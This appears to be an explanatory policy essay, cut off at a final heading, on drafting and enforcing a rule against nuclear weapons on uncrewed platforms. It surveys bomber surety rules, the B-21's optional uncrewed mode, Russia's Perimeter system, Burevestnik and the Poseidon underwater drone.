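# Keeping nuclear weapons off uncrewed platforms: how to draw and enforce the line

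## Nuclear launch platforms, delivery vehicles and what the crew does

A launch platform, such as a bomber, submarine or missile site, holds a nuclear weapon and launches it. A delivery vehicle, such as a bomb, missile or torpedo, then carries the warhead to its target. Missiles have no crew, but bombers and submarines have always had one. The proposal to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed platforms would make that practice a rule. States could still put warheads on missiles, but not on uncrewed aircraft or undersea craft that can return to base.

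The proposal now matters in practice because the United States is building a bomber, the B-21, that may one day fly without a crew, and because Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Anyone writing or judging such a rule needs to know what the people on board do, since a radio link and software would have to do it instead.

### What launches and what flies

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, distinguish nuclear launch platforms from nuclear delivery vehicles. A launch platform launches the weapon. It can be a submarine, an aircraft, a missile silo together with its control centre, or the heavy truck that carries, raises and fires a mobile missile. A delivery vehicle is the bomb, missile or torpedo that carries the warhead from the platform to the target. Platforms have historically been crewed, whereas delivery vehicles have been uncrewed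 and are not meant to be recovered.

Software already flies the delivery vehicles. After launch, an intercontinental ballistic missile steers itself using inertial sensors and, in some designs, the stars, but by then the decision to attack has already been made. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, point out that launching a nuclear missile means ordering an attack, whereas sending out a drone that can return does not. Leaders might send the drone to warn an adversary, or to have it in position in case they later choose to attack. The decision to strike then comes hours after take-off, if at all, and until then the weapon has no crew with it.

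Horowitz and colleagues concede in a footnote that the line between launch platforms and delivery vehicles is unclear in one case. Some delivery vehicles might be able to loiter, circling until someone authorises the strike. Launching one would not yet mean an attack, even though the vehicle never comes back.

The vocabulary is not settled either. The 2025 article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* classes airplanes as delivery vehicles and air bases as platforms, so in its terms a ban on "uncrewed nuclear platforms" would not cover a drone bomber. Horowitz and colleagues group bombers with submarines, as things that launch a weapon and can return, and their classification is more useful for this purpose.

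### One weapon on a bomber, from loading to release

Nuclear surety means the measures that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, sums these up as the "always/never rule": a weapon must always work when the President authorises its use, and must never detonate otherwise. For the "never" requirement, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals may not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a crash. The two requirements are in tension, because a lock that stops a wrongful launch can also delay a rightful one. Scott Sagan, a scholar of nuclear accidents whom Horowitz and colleagues cite, considers it effectively impossible to satisfy both.

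A bomber's crew works on both halves at once. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for U.S. Strategic Bomber Aircraft* (2024), which cover the B-2 and the B-52, show in outline how a weapon moves through the process.

The work begins on the ground, where specialists load the weapon and check that it is in a safe state. Under the two-person rule, with narrow exceptions, at least two authorised people must be present for any operation on the weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) describes the rule's purpose as preventing a lone individual from carrying out an incorrect or unauthorised act on a nuclear weapon. Both people have also passed a reliability programme, with a security investigation, a medical evaluation and repeated checks afterwards. The rule protects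 well against one saboteur or one careless technician, but less well against two people who collude or share the same false belief.

The two-person rule still applies once the weapon is on the aircraft. At least two qualified aircrew must start the engines, two must be aboard while the bomber taxis, and two authorised people must be in the cockpit even when it is towed across the airfield. The current rules do not allow the aircraft to be empty during any of these steps, although a new type of bomber would need its own rules.

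In U.S. Air Force usage, custody means responsibility for controlling a weapon, its movement and access to it, and an organisation can hold that responsibility from far away. Physical custody is narrower because it requires the people in control to be with the weapon. The air force has both kinds of custody when a crewed bomber carries the weapon, but with a drone it would lose physical custody at take-off. It would still be responsible for the weapon, though none of its members could reach it.

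A bomber may take off ready for a strike even if no one has decided to strike. The rules permit such a flight when the appropriate authority directs it, as part of an authorised dispersal, or when the base is under threat of imminent attack and the aircraft must leave to survive. So a crewed bomber, too, can wait in the air with nuclear weapons while leaders decide whether to strike. The crew keeps the weapons in a safe state throughout.

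An authenticated order changes this. Only the President can authorise nuclear use, and the order reaches the crew as a coded message, which they must check is genuine. The order also supplies the authorisation code that the bomber's pre-arming circuit needs, which is not held on the aircraft. Many weapons have a further coded lock, the permissive action link, which blocks arming until someone enters the right code. A rogue crew would therefore lack the codes, and an outsider who stole them would still have to deceive the crew. The requirement for an authenticated order holds in any emergency, and the safety rules also apply in wartime.

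Modern American nuclear weapons isolate the parts that cause the detonation behind two independent safety switches. One responds to the weapon's motion along its expected path. The other responds only to a signal of human intent. According to the Department of Defense, that signal cannot be stored in the weapon, and a human must enter it. The requirement does not specify where that person must be, so a drone's designers might argue that an officer at a ground station would satisfy it.

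Leaders can recall a nuclear-armed aircraft until it releases its bomb or cruise missile. If a recall or termination message arrives, the crew re-locks the weapons as soon as practical, if the aircraft allows this from the cockpit, and flies home. If the crew expects to lose the aircraft, it makes the weapons safe and, where equipment and time permit, disables critical components so that the warheads no longer work.

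People on board do not always know what they are carrying, however. In August 2007 a B-52 flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles, and nobody noticed for more than a day, the Sun Journal reported. Ground crews should have removed the warheads before the flight. A six-week investigation found widespread disregard for the handling rules, and the Air Force punished 70 airmen. The incident is poor evidence for drones, since the error began on the ground and an uncrewed aircraft would have carried the same missiles. But it does show that a rule requiring only that people be on board can be met while no one is knowingly in control of the weapons.

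### Submarines and silos

Like the bomber, a ballistic missile submarine goes on patrol with its weapons and returns without anyone having decided to use them. Its crew lives alongside the missiles throughout the patrol but needs an authorisation code from outside the submarine to launch one.

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, the leader's order to launch passes down a human chain of command in every known arrangement. That chain is also responsible for stopping unauthorised launches.

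A silo missile's crew works away from the missile. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), two officers are on duty together in an underground launch control centre, and both must authenticate an order before they send a launch command. At least two centres normally monitor each silo, and either can block a launch, so one crew can stop an improper launch by another. Usually no one is at the silo itself, which relies on locks, sensors and distance, with people close enough to come if something breaks. The rules require a guard team to stay there when remote monitoring fails, when the alarms stop reporting correctly or when someone may have compromised a lock.

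### Nobody on board, remote control and autonomy

People discussing nuclear drones often confuse three separate properties of a machine. An uncrewed machine has nobody on board. A remotely controlled machine is steered by somebody elsewhere through a communications link. An autonomous machine can do some task for a while without human input, whether or not anyone is on board.

Whether an aircraft has a crew is separate from how autonomous it is. An airliner on autopilot has a crew but holds its course autonomously, while a small drone under a pilot's continuous control has no crew and very little autonomy. A drone can also become autonomous in mid-flight, since one that loses its link may switch to software that flies it home. Autonomy doesn't require modern AI that learns. Horowitz and colleagues mostly use the term "autonomous systems" for older software that follows fixed if-then rules.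 They call it supervised autonomy when a human watches and can step in ("on the loop"), and full autonomy when no one supervises for a period. A human "in the loop" has to give positive input before the system acts.

These differences determine whether commanders can recall a nuclear-armed drone. Under remote control, they can do so only while the link works. Cutting the link and letting the drone run on its own software would close off some routes for a hacker, but Horowitz and colleagues note that commanders could then no longer recall it. Of the three arrangements, only a crew allows someone to lock or disable the weapon after radio contact is lost.

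A remote operator may also contribute less than the phrase "in the loop" suggests. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. Both times, human operators had the final say on firing and trusted the automated system's output.

### Perimeter, where software enters the launch decision

The most famous case of nuclear automation is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which doesn't involve drones. The Soviet Union reportedly built it in the 1980s to guarantee retaliation if a surprise attack killed its leaders. According to accounts that Horowitz and colleagues collected from former Soviet officers, officials would switch it on in a crisis. Light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would then look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the military's General Staff.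 If no order to halt came within a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour, launch authority would pass to the officers on duty in a bunker. They would fire rockets that flew over the country, transmitting launch codes to the missile silos below.

Those officers might be quite junior. IEEE Spectrum relays that one could be a 25-year-old fresh from the academy. On this account, though, people still take the last step. Accounts conflict on whether the system ever entered service. Some former officials maintained that the Soviet Union studied a dead hand, and perhaps developed it, but never put it into service, though it is unclear whether they meant a fully automatic version. According to Depp and Scharre, senior Russian officials said in 2011 that the system was "combat ready" and in 2018 that it had improved. Its stated purpose was to calm Soviet leaders, who would not need to fire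 at the first ambiguous warning if retaliation was certain anyway.

Perimeter automates part of the path to a launch decision by judging that an attack has happened and then transferring launch authority. It doesn't remove the crew from any bomber or submarine. A drone bomber would remove the crew but could leave the launch decision to people. Even if a president deliberated for a week and gave the order personally, and a dozen officers passed it on, nobody would have been with the weapon while it circled. A government can therefore promise that humans will always make the decision to use nuclear weapons, as several have, and build nuclear-armed drones without breaking that promise. A rule against uncrewed platforms would prohibit those drones, but a government that kept a crew on every aircraft could still build a dead hand.

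### Custody before the strike decision

Depp and Scharre argue that a nuclear weapon should never leave the physical custody of people before a human has decided to carry out a strike. In their view, direct physical human control up to that decision is the only way to maintain surety.

The argument for physical custody is too strong if taken literally. Silo missiles spend their service lives with no one beside them, yet the U.S. Air Force holds that their safeguards meet the surety standards. But a silo is fixed, locked and within reach of guards, and its missile leaves only when someone launches it in a strike. A drone on patrol has none of these protections. The argument is therefore strongest for weapons that travel, and a drafter who uses it has to explain why a bomber needs a crew beside the weapon when a silo does not.

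## Sorting aircraft: crewed bombers, optionally crewed bombers and drones

The proposed rule against nuclear-armed uncrewed platforms would prohibit an aircraft carrying nuclear weapons only if it has nobody on board, is built to return, and can take off before leaders have decided to strike.

| Aircraft | People on board | Meant to return | When leaders decide to strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-2 or B-52 bomber | Yes | Yes | Before take-off or in flight |
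| B-21 with its standard crew | Yes, two pilots | Yes | Before take-off or in flight |
| B-21 flown empty, if the Air Force ever adopts that mode | No | Yes | Before take-off or in flight |
| Drone escorting a nuclear bomber | No | Usually | No nuclear weapon on the drone |
| Air-launched nuclear cruise missile | No | No | Before launch |
| Burevestnik, Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile | No | No | Before launch, or possibly in flight |

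The B-21 has two rows because the rule could allow or bar nuclear weapons on it, depending on whether the Air Force flies it with a crew.

### The B-21's uncrewed option

The B-21 Raider is a stealth bomber that Northrop Grumman is building for the U.S. Air Force to carry conventional and nuclear weapons. The Air Force plans to buy at least 100, and production is projected to reach seven to nine a year (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The first operational aircraft should reach Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota in 2027. Once the B-1 and B-2 retire, the B-21 and the B-52 will make up the entire American bomber force.

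The Pentagon planned for the option of uncrewed flight before the B-21 had a name. In January 2011, Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, announced that the new bomber could be piloted remotely. According to The War Zone's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities*, a 2015 audit by the Pentagon's Inspector General lists the requirement as "capable of manned and unmanned operations". Journalists later obtained the audit in heavily redacted form. A Pentagon memo attached to it directs the Air Force to deliver a bomber with that capability.

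For several years after the LRS-B programme began in 2010, Air Force leaders said that the first version would not be fully configured to carry nuclear weapons. The service later decided that the baseline aircraft would be nuclear-capable "on day one", with the necessary wiring and structure built in, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First LRS-B Will Have Nuclear Capability* recounts.

The bomber could meet both of these requirements without ever flying a nuclear mission uncrewed. The Air Force could fly it without a crew on conventional raids or between bases, and put a crew aboard whenever it carried a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon blacked out so much of the 2015 audit that outsiders can't tell whether anyone ever specified uncrewed nuclear missions.

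The U.S. Air Force fact sheet *B-21 Raider* still describes the bomber as nuclear-capable and designed to accommodate operation with or without a crew. When the Air Force unveiled the aircraft in 2022, spokesperson Ann Stefanek said more cautiously that the design was "provisioned for the possibility", but that nobody had decided to fly it without a crew. This may mean only that engineers left room for equipment they could add later, so it doesn't show that the aircraft can fly a whole mission uncrewed today.

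### Generals' doubts and the *RPA Vector*

Senior officers have been cool towards the idea from the start. Lieutenant General James Kowalski, a former head of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers, told reporters that he had seen no good argument for an uncrewed aircraft in the global strike mission. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he was "not particularly vested either way", but he asked whether software could provide surety and bring a half-billion-dollar aircraft home every time in a chaotic environment. His objection was partly about nuclear control and partly about money, and better software could resolve some of it.

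The U.S. Air Force came closest to an institutional position in *RPA Vector* (2014), its planning document for remotely piloted aircraft through 2038. In a short passage on nuclear strike, *RPA Vector* says that such missions "may not be technically feasible unless safeguards are developed", and that even with safeguards the Air Force might not consider uncrewed aircraft for them. It also calls for ethical discussions and policy decisions "in the near term" so that the technology doesn't develop without guidance.

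That is a warning, and a drafter shouldn't cite it as a prohibition, because both of its key statements use the word "may". The same passage gives headquarters staff a part in developing uncrewed aircraft's "roles in the nuclear enterprise", so the planners evidently expected some such roles, though these could be as modest as surveillance or relaying messages. A page earlier, in a discussion of precision attack, they refer to potential uncrewed versions of long-range strike aircraft. They left the choice between crewed and uncrewed aircraft to the command responsible for each mission, which for nuclear deterrence is Global Strike Command.

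General Robin Rand, who then led that command, made the most often quoted remark on the subject at a conference in September 2016. He said that the Air Force was planning on a crewed B-21 and that he very much liked having a man or woman "in the loop", especially for the nuclear mission. He was stating a preference, and he introduced the remark with the words "if you had to pin me down" (*Air Force Wants to Keep Man in the Loop with B-21 Raider*, 2016).

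Rand's wording can also mislead, because he was talking about a pilot in the cockpit. In policy debates, the human in the loop can be far from the weapon, so an officer flying a drone from a ground station would fit the phrase without being what Rand wanted. In the same article, another official, Randall Walden, whose office managed the bomber's development, confirmed that uncrewed flight remained a basic requirement and treated its timing as the open question.

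Horowitz and colleagues conclude from the *RPA Vector* and Rand's remark that the United States is very unlikely to operate the B-21 remotely with nuclear weapons aboard. That seems right for the next several years, but it is less useful to a treaty negotiator who has to reassure another government about the 2040s, because commanders retire and their successors may think differently.

### One pilot or two

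A commander's view can settle little, as the Air Force's choice of crew for the B-21 showed. The cockpit has two seats. In a memo of 15 August 2025, General Thomas Bussiere, then head of Global Strike Command, recommended filling them with one pilot and one weapon systems officer, who manages weapons, sensors and electronic warfare. He argued that the aircraft's many jobs, including managing a battle in real time, required a mix of skills. Aviation Week first reported the memo that November, and a senior Air Force official told The War Zone that it was "pre-decisional".

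The proposal would give the B-21 only one pilot, unlike the bombers America flies now. The B-2 has two pilots, and the B-1 and B-52 have two pilots plus weapon systems officers. The Aviationist's *B-21 Raider Plan Could See Second Pilot Replaced with WSO* (2025) points out that a second pilot can take over if the first is hurt. In a B-21 with a single pilot, the weapon systems officer would almost certainly have to fly at times.

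The War Zone also inferred that if the Air Force was comfortable with one pilot, the B-21 probably already had a high degree of automation, which might one day allow fully uncrewed flight. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because fighters such as the F-15E have long flown with one pilot and one weapons officer without needing advanced autonomy. The same article called fully uncrewed B-21 operations "very aspirational".

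On 9 July 2026 the Air Force rejected Bussiere's proposal. The B-21 "will officially operate with a two-pilot crew complement", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement*, and selected weapons officers will be able to retrain as pilots. The announcement's only stated reason is that two pilots best suit the aircraft's "mission profile". The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Confirms Two-Pilot Crew For B-21 Raider* (2026) suggests that this probably means long missions, during which two pilots can take turns to sleep. In June 2025, B-2 crews flew for about 37 hours to strike Iranian nuclear sites and return.

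The July announcement settled the standard crew, but it is poor evidence that the Air Force has considered and rejected an uncrewed B-21. Both sides of the argument assumed a crew of two and disagreed about which two people it should be. Bussiere's plan would have kept people aboard with a nuclear weapon, as the final decision does.

The announcement contains nothing about uncrewed flight, nuclear or conventional. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot*, writes that it is unclear whether the service might return even to the single-pilot idea, and that the aircraft's automation might someday allow an uncrewed mode. The fact sheet's reference to uncrewed operation is consistent with a standard crew of two, since an optional mode is a departure from the standard.

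The place to look for a formal American bar on uncrewed nuclear missions is the B-21's nuclear safety rules. If the Air Force carries over the two-person requirement from the B-2 and B-52, it will in effect prohibit uncrewed nuclear sorties. It could lift that prohibition by rewriting its own rules, without consulting anyone abroad.

### Why anyone would want the cockpit empty

The War Zone lists some ordinary reasons to fly a B-21 without a crew. If the bomber were shot down, the Air Force would not have to plan a rescue deep inside territory defended well enough to defeat a stealth aircraft. It could also move aircraft between bases without tying up pilots. But an uncrewed bomber that came down abroad would expose some of the country's most sensitive technology.

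The main attraction of uncrewed aircraft for nuclear missions is endurance. The longest B-2 sortie lasted a little over 44 hours, with two pilots sharing a camp bed. Uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80 hours, and Horowitz and colleagues expect that with refuelling they could stay up for several days, until they ran low on engine lubricant or reached some other mechanical limit. A government that feared losing its bombers on the ground might want to keep some in the air at all times, and it could keep them near a target for longer as a signal.

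Refuelling would have to work without a pilot on the receiving aircraft. By 2014, according to the *RPA Vector*, Air Force researchers had tested automated refuelling with a crewed tanker and a simulated drone. In a separate demonstration, two large Global Hawk drones had flown the refuelling approach up to a stable position just short of contact. The *RPA Vector* also envisaged uncrewed tankers. A nuclear patrol lasting several days would depend on automated refuelling working repeatedly with the weapon aboard.

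Saving money is a weaker reason, at least for large aircraft. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, suggested a separate drone bomber with a range comparable to the B-21's. The War Zone's *Stealth Bomber Drone To Compliment The B-21 Raider* reported that he called the idea "more speculative" than his other plans and did not mean an uncrewed B-21. The Air Force then dropped the idea because, Kendall said in Flying's *Air Force Backs Off Pairing B-21 Bomber With Combat Drone*, removing the crew from a large aircraft doesn't reduce its cost by much.

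A poorer nuclear state might reason differently, because it would be comparing a small drone with a bomber it could not afford. Horowitz and colleagues think such a state might see drones as a cheaper, longer-range substitute, though a cheap drone would also be easier to shoot down.

### Escorts and weapon carriers

Most drones in current plans for nuclear-capable air forces are escorts. They scout, jam radars, draw fire or attack air defences for a crewed aircraft that carries the nuclear weapon. Escorts can make a nuclear attack more likely to succeed, and an adversary may object to them for that reason. But the weapon stays in human custody, so a rule about uncrewed nuclear platforms need not cover them.

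The American version is the collaborative combat aircraft, a drone designed first to accompany fighters. General Stephen Davis, who took over Global Strike Command after Bussiere, told The War Zone that such drones might later join the bombers, and that the B-21 would be a more logical partner than the B-52 (*B-21 Raider Future Insights From Global Strike Command's Top General*). He added that the drones lack the range for missions that start in the United States.

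France has the clearest plan that links a drone to a nuclear aircraft. In October 2024 its armed forces minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced a stealthy combat drone to accompany the next version of the Rafale fighter, the F5, from about 2033. Under the published plan, the crewed F5 is due to carry France's next air-launched nuclear missile, and the drone is meant to help it get through air defences.

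China showed the same division at its September 2025 military parade. It displayed a long-range nuclear missile for its crewed H-6N bomber and, separately, a range of combat drones. Including both in one parade is not evidence that China intends to put a nuclear weapon on a drone.

Russia is the only state where a senior officer has described something closer to what the rule would prohibit. Horowitz and colleagues report that a Russian Air Force lieutenant general said in 2012 that the country could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. They connect the remark with Russia's efforts to offset American military superiority. He was forecasting about thirty years ahead, and a drafter should give his remark about as much weight as Rand's in the other direction. Russia's best-known large combat drone, the S-70 Okhotnik, is a less distant project, but Russia has presented it mainly as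 a partner for the crewed Su-57 fighter.

Whether a drone is an escort or a nuclear carrier depends on what it carries on a given day. A large enough escort with an internal weapons bay might be able to hold a nuclear bomb, and nobody could tell from a distance whether it did. This makes inspection difficult and is one reason a rule can't rely on what a government calls its aircraft.

A drone that scatters radioactive material is a different kind of weapon because it contaminates an area without a nuclear explosion. Horowitz and colleagues mention a report that North Korea may have considered using drones this way against South Korea's population. A rule meant to cover such drones would have to mention radiological weapons explicitly.

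### Pilotless bombers and a drone helicopter

The U.S. Air Force has changed where it draws the line between bombers and missiles before. In the early 1950s it gave its missiles bomber designations. The Matador, a nuclear-capable cruise missile, was the B-61 and was assigned to "pilotless bomber" squadrons. The Snark, a cruise missile with intercontinental range, was the B-62. Even the Atlas, the first American intercontinental ballistic missile, began as the B-65. In the mid-1950s the service switched to missile designations without changing the weapons.

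An armed Matador or Snark would have flown one way, towards a target that someone had already decided to attack, so neither is a precedent for uncrewed nuclear bombers, although an opponent of the rule might cite them as one. The physical difference between a missile and an uncrewed bomber can still be small. Some test versions of the Snark had skids and could land for reuse, while the armed version would have released its warhead over the target and crashed. A drafter who classifies aircraft by whether they return therefore has to apply that test to the armed version in its intended use.

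The U.S. Navy's QH-50, a small uncrewed helicopter, comes much closer to the modern problem because it was recoverable and its operators could send it out before anyone decided to attack. It flew from destroyers in the 1960s to attack submarines beyond the range of the ships' other weapons. One controller on deck handled take-off and landing. Another, inside the ship, steered it by radar towards the submarine and released a homing torpedo. The helicopter was then meant to fly back.

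Some histories list a nuclear depth charge among the weapons the QH-50 could carry. If the Navy had armed it that way, the QH-50 would be a direct precedent for a nuclear-armed uncrewed platform and would contradict the claim that every nuclear-armed platform has had a crew. But a list of possible weapons usually reflects what designers intended or what the airframe could lift. It doesn't prove that the Navy certified the combination as safe or flew the drone with a live nuclear weapon. Until someone produces a certification record or a loading order, the QH-50 is good evidence only that a navy once trusted a recoverable drone with torpedoes.

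### Burevestnik

Burevestnik, which NATO calls Skyfall, is a Russian cruise missile that uses a small nuclear reactor for propulsion and can carry a nuclear warhead. Vladimir Putin announced it in March 2018 and claimed practically unlimited range. An ordinary cruise missile runs out of fuel within hours, but one with a working reactor could stay in the air until some part of it failed.

On 26 October 2025 Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, told Putin that a test of the missile five days earlier had succeeded. He said it flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours under nuclear power and could fly farther. Those figures imply an average speed of roughly 930 kilometres an hour, about that of an airliner. The head of Norway's military intelligence service confirmed that Russia had launched the missile from Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago. His confirmation supports the launch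 but not the distance, and Russia is the only source for the claim about the reactor.

Putin responded by ordering officials to prepare the infrastructure to deploy the missile, and said they still had to determine how to use it. Russia was therefore describing a weapon it had tested but not yet put into service. In late 2026 a drafter should still treat the missile as tested but not in service unless Russia or a foreign intelligence service offers firmer evidence of deployment.

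Burevestnik is a delivery vehicle by the usual tests, since it isn't meant to come back. But delivery vehicles are exempt because launching one means that someone has decided to strike, and launching a missile that can circle for a day or more need not mean that. Leaders could launch it during a crisis as a warning, or to save it from an attack on its base, and decide later whether to strike. Jim Hockenhull, then head of British Defence Intelligence, warned in 2020 that Burevestnik could loiter almost indefinitely. If it can, it falls under the exception that Horowitz and colleagues concede for vehicles that wait in the air for permission to attack.

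Russia could use the missile that way only if commanders could send it orders in flight, keeping the decision to strike open after launch. An order to stand down would also have to bring the missile down somewhere harmless, with its reactor and warhead. Russia's public claims are about the missile's range and ability to avoid missile defences, and don't establish that it has such a communications link. If it simply follows a programmed route, launching it commits Russia to the attack, however many hours the flight takes.

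The United States once designed a weapon that would have been even harder to classify. Project Pluto, cancelled in 1964, ran nuclear ramjet engines on the ground in Nevada for a supersonic missile that never flew. The missile was to carry several hydrogen bombs and drop them on separate targets, and planners considered having it circle over the ocean until it received the order to attack. Although it could have waited and dropped bombs like a bomber, it would not have returned from its mission.

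A rule that covers only recoverable aircraft would permit both of these weapons. It would also allow a state to build a long-endurance nuclear drone, leave off the landing gear and call it a missile. A drafter could close that gap by also covering any uncrewed vehicle that can wait in flight for a strike order. But the ability to receive an order depends mostly on radios and software, which are harder to see than landing gear, and Russia could deny that Burevestnik has that ability.

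## Sorting underwater systems: Poseidon, its carrier submarines and other undersea drones

Poseidon is a nuclear-powered Russian underwater drone with a nuclear warhead. As with Burevestnik, the question is whether launching it means that someone has decided to attack. This is harder to answer for an underwater drone because it can stop. A cruise missile falls if its engine stops, but a drone in the sea might lie still for weeks and then move off. Russia could therefore use Poseidon as a very large torpedo or as a small uncrewed submarine.

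### From the submarine to the coast

A crewed submarine carries Poseidon to sea. The newest carrier, the Khabarovsk, has a crew of about 100 and can stay out for 90 to 120 days, according to Army Recognition's *Russia may begin first sea trials of Khabarovsk nuclear submarine in 2026*. Until launch, the crew has physical custody of the weapon, as it would of a ballistic missile. The crew then ejects Poseidon, and a booster engine drives it clear of the hull. Poseidon's reactor starts, and the weapon travels by itself to a point off an enemy coast or near a group of warships, where the warhead explodes under water.

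Vladimir Putin has said that Russia tested Poseidon's launch and reactor start together. Its long transit and final attack are known only from descriptions of what the weapon is supposed to do.

The published figures vary a good deal. Firm details are "almost non-existent", according to *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (TWZ, formerly The War Zone, 2025).

| Feature | Claimed or estimated figure | Independent support |
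|---|---|---|
| Length | 16 to 24 metres, often given as 20 | Satellite images from 2021 seem to show a test round, or a stand-in of similar size, on a Russian ship |
| Diameter | 1.5 to 2 metres | The same images, roughly |
| Weight | 100 to 110 tonnes | None |
| Speed | 60 to 70 knots, with some claims above 100 | None |
| Maximum depth | 1,000 metres | None |
| Range | 10,000 kilometres, or "practically unlimited" | None |
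| Explosive yield | Up to 2 megatons | None |

TWZ considers the 100-knot speed claimed for Poseidon a probable exaggeration. Even 60 knots would be remarkable, since the power a vehicle needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so going from 30 knots to 60 takes about eight times as much. Poseidon would also make far more noise at the higher speed, so it probably couldn't be both fast and hard to hear at once.

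Calculations and modelling contradict Russian commentators' claim that a Poseidon explosion would raise a radioactive tsunami, according to The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* (2026). Contamination is a more credible danger. In 1946 the United States set off a much smaller nuclear device under water at Bikini Atoll, and the spray left most of the target ships so radioactive that the navy could not clean them.

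### What Russia has announced since 2015

The idea of a giant nuclear torpedo is older than Poseidon. In the early 1950s Soviet designers planned the T-15, a torpedo about 24 metres long with a thermonuclear warhead for destroying naval bases. Its batteries would have carried it only a few tens of kilometres, so a submarine would have had to bring it close to a defended shore. Soviet leaders cancelled it in 1954. Poseidon's nuclear reactor removes that limit on range. Design work on Poseidon began in the late 1980s or early 1990s, according to 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese digest of an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia.

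Poseidon first became public in 2015, when a Russian television camera caught a page about it, under the name Status-6, at a meeting between Putin and defence-industry officials. Its stated purpose was to damage an enemy's coastal economy and contaminate wide areas, making them unusable for military or economic activity for a long time. Putin announced the weapon on 1 March 2018. According to Коммерсантъ's *ВМФ России получил носитель для подводного дрона «Посейдон»*, Russia said then that it could carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. That would let Russia describe any particular Poseidon as conventional.

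In January 2023 the state news agency TASS reported that the submarine Belgorod had launched mock-ups of Poseidon. TWZ wrote that the crew probably just ejected them, with no reactor running. Within days TASS reported that a factory had made the first batch of the weapons. If that second report is right, production began more than two years before the first test in which, according to Putin, a Poseidon left a submarine and ran on its reactor.

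Putin said on 29 October 2025 that Russia had tested Poseidon the day before. He said the vehicle left its carrier submarine using a booster engine and then ran on nuclear power for "a certain amount of time", but he gave no distance, speed or depth. TWZ found no independent verification and few of the ship and aircraft movements that might accompany such a test, although an analyst had noticed six unidentified ships off Novaya Zemlya that day. Norway confirmed the Burevestnik launch, but the claim that Poseidon was tested comes only from Putin.

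Outsiders can observe the carrier submarines more easily. Russia laid down the Khabarovsk in July 2014, nearly four years before announcing the weapon it was to carry. The shipyard at Severodvinsk held a launch ceremony on 1 November 2025 and, according to Army Recognition, put the boat in the water on 30 November. It first went to sea on 17 August 2026, according to Russian military blogs cited by Nilsen (2026) in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*. Neither the shipyard nor state media had published anything official about the voyage when the article appeared.

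The Khabarovsk was supposed to enter service in 2020. A second boat, the Orenburg, is under construction. TWZ's *Russia's New Nuclear Torpedo-Carrying Submarine Has Been Launched* (2025) mentions two or three more of the class after the Khabarovsk, and reports that the next carrier might use a different hull. Russia is evidently spending heavily on submarines for Poseidon, which is good evidence that it wants the weapon, but a finished submarine can't show that the weapon works.

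### Conflicting reports about service in 2026

News reports in 2026 often conflated three claims: that the Russian navy has a submarine able to carry Poseidon, that Russia has manufactured the weapon, and that the weapon is on duty. Only the first is well supported.

Much of the confusion began on 26 July, when Admiral Alexander Moiseyev, the navy's commander, told a Russian television channel that "we already have such a carrier" but did not name the submarine. His statement is true of the Belgorod, which the navy received in July 2022. According to *Главком Моисеев*, from another Russian channel, ТВ Центр, he meant the Khabarovsk, but that boat did not begin sea trials until three weeks later. The headline of ИноСМИ's *Россия достала козырь* (2026), a Russian translation of a Military Watch Magazine article, announced that the drone had gone on combat duty, although the article quotes the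 admiral only about the carrier.

The same thing happened in October, when Горбунов (2026), in *Под шум боя*, marked the anniversary of the claimed test in Izvestia under a headline about how the navy had gained a new underwater weapon. Yet according to Izvestia, as relayed by 凤凰网, the test programme was still under way. Dmitry Kornev, a military analyst, expected the Belgorod to complete a full set of trials before the navy's combat units received the weapon. Izvestia's experts thought that the first Poseidons would go on duty in the ocean before 2030, and that the navy would receive the Khabarovsk in the next year or two.

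Sources less friendly to the Russian government reach a similar conclusion. The Insider found no confirmation that Poseidon exists "as a finished, deployable weapon", and Army Recognition noted that Russia had not declared it fully operational. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) forecast further delays across Russia's nuclear modernisation programme. According to El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* (2026), the Khabarovsk had to pass its remaining checks before the navy would accept it.

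A drafter in late 2026 should therefore treat Poseidon as a weapon in testing, with one carrier submarine in the navy and another on trials. That status could change quickly, and Russia might announce the change on an anniversary or during a crisis, before anyone outside the country could check it.

The Belgorod's capacity is also uncertain. TWZ says it has room for six Poseidons, The Insider says it has four launch tubes, and the Izvestia account mentions only "several" launchers. None of them provides a photograph or official document that settles the matter. Most reports give the Khabarovsk six tubes, but The Insider calls that number unconfirmed. Together the two boats might hold ten or twelve weapons, if Russia builds that many. A negotiator who wants to limit numbers would need Russia to declare the tubes, since published estimates can't serve as a baseline.

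### Fired at a target, left at sea or placed on the seabed

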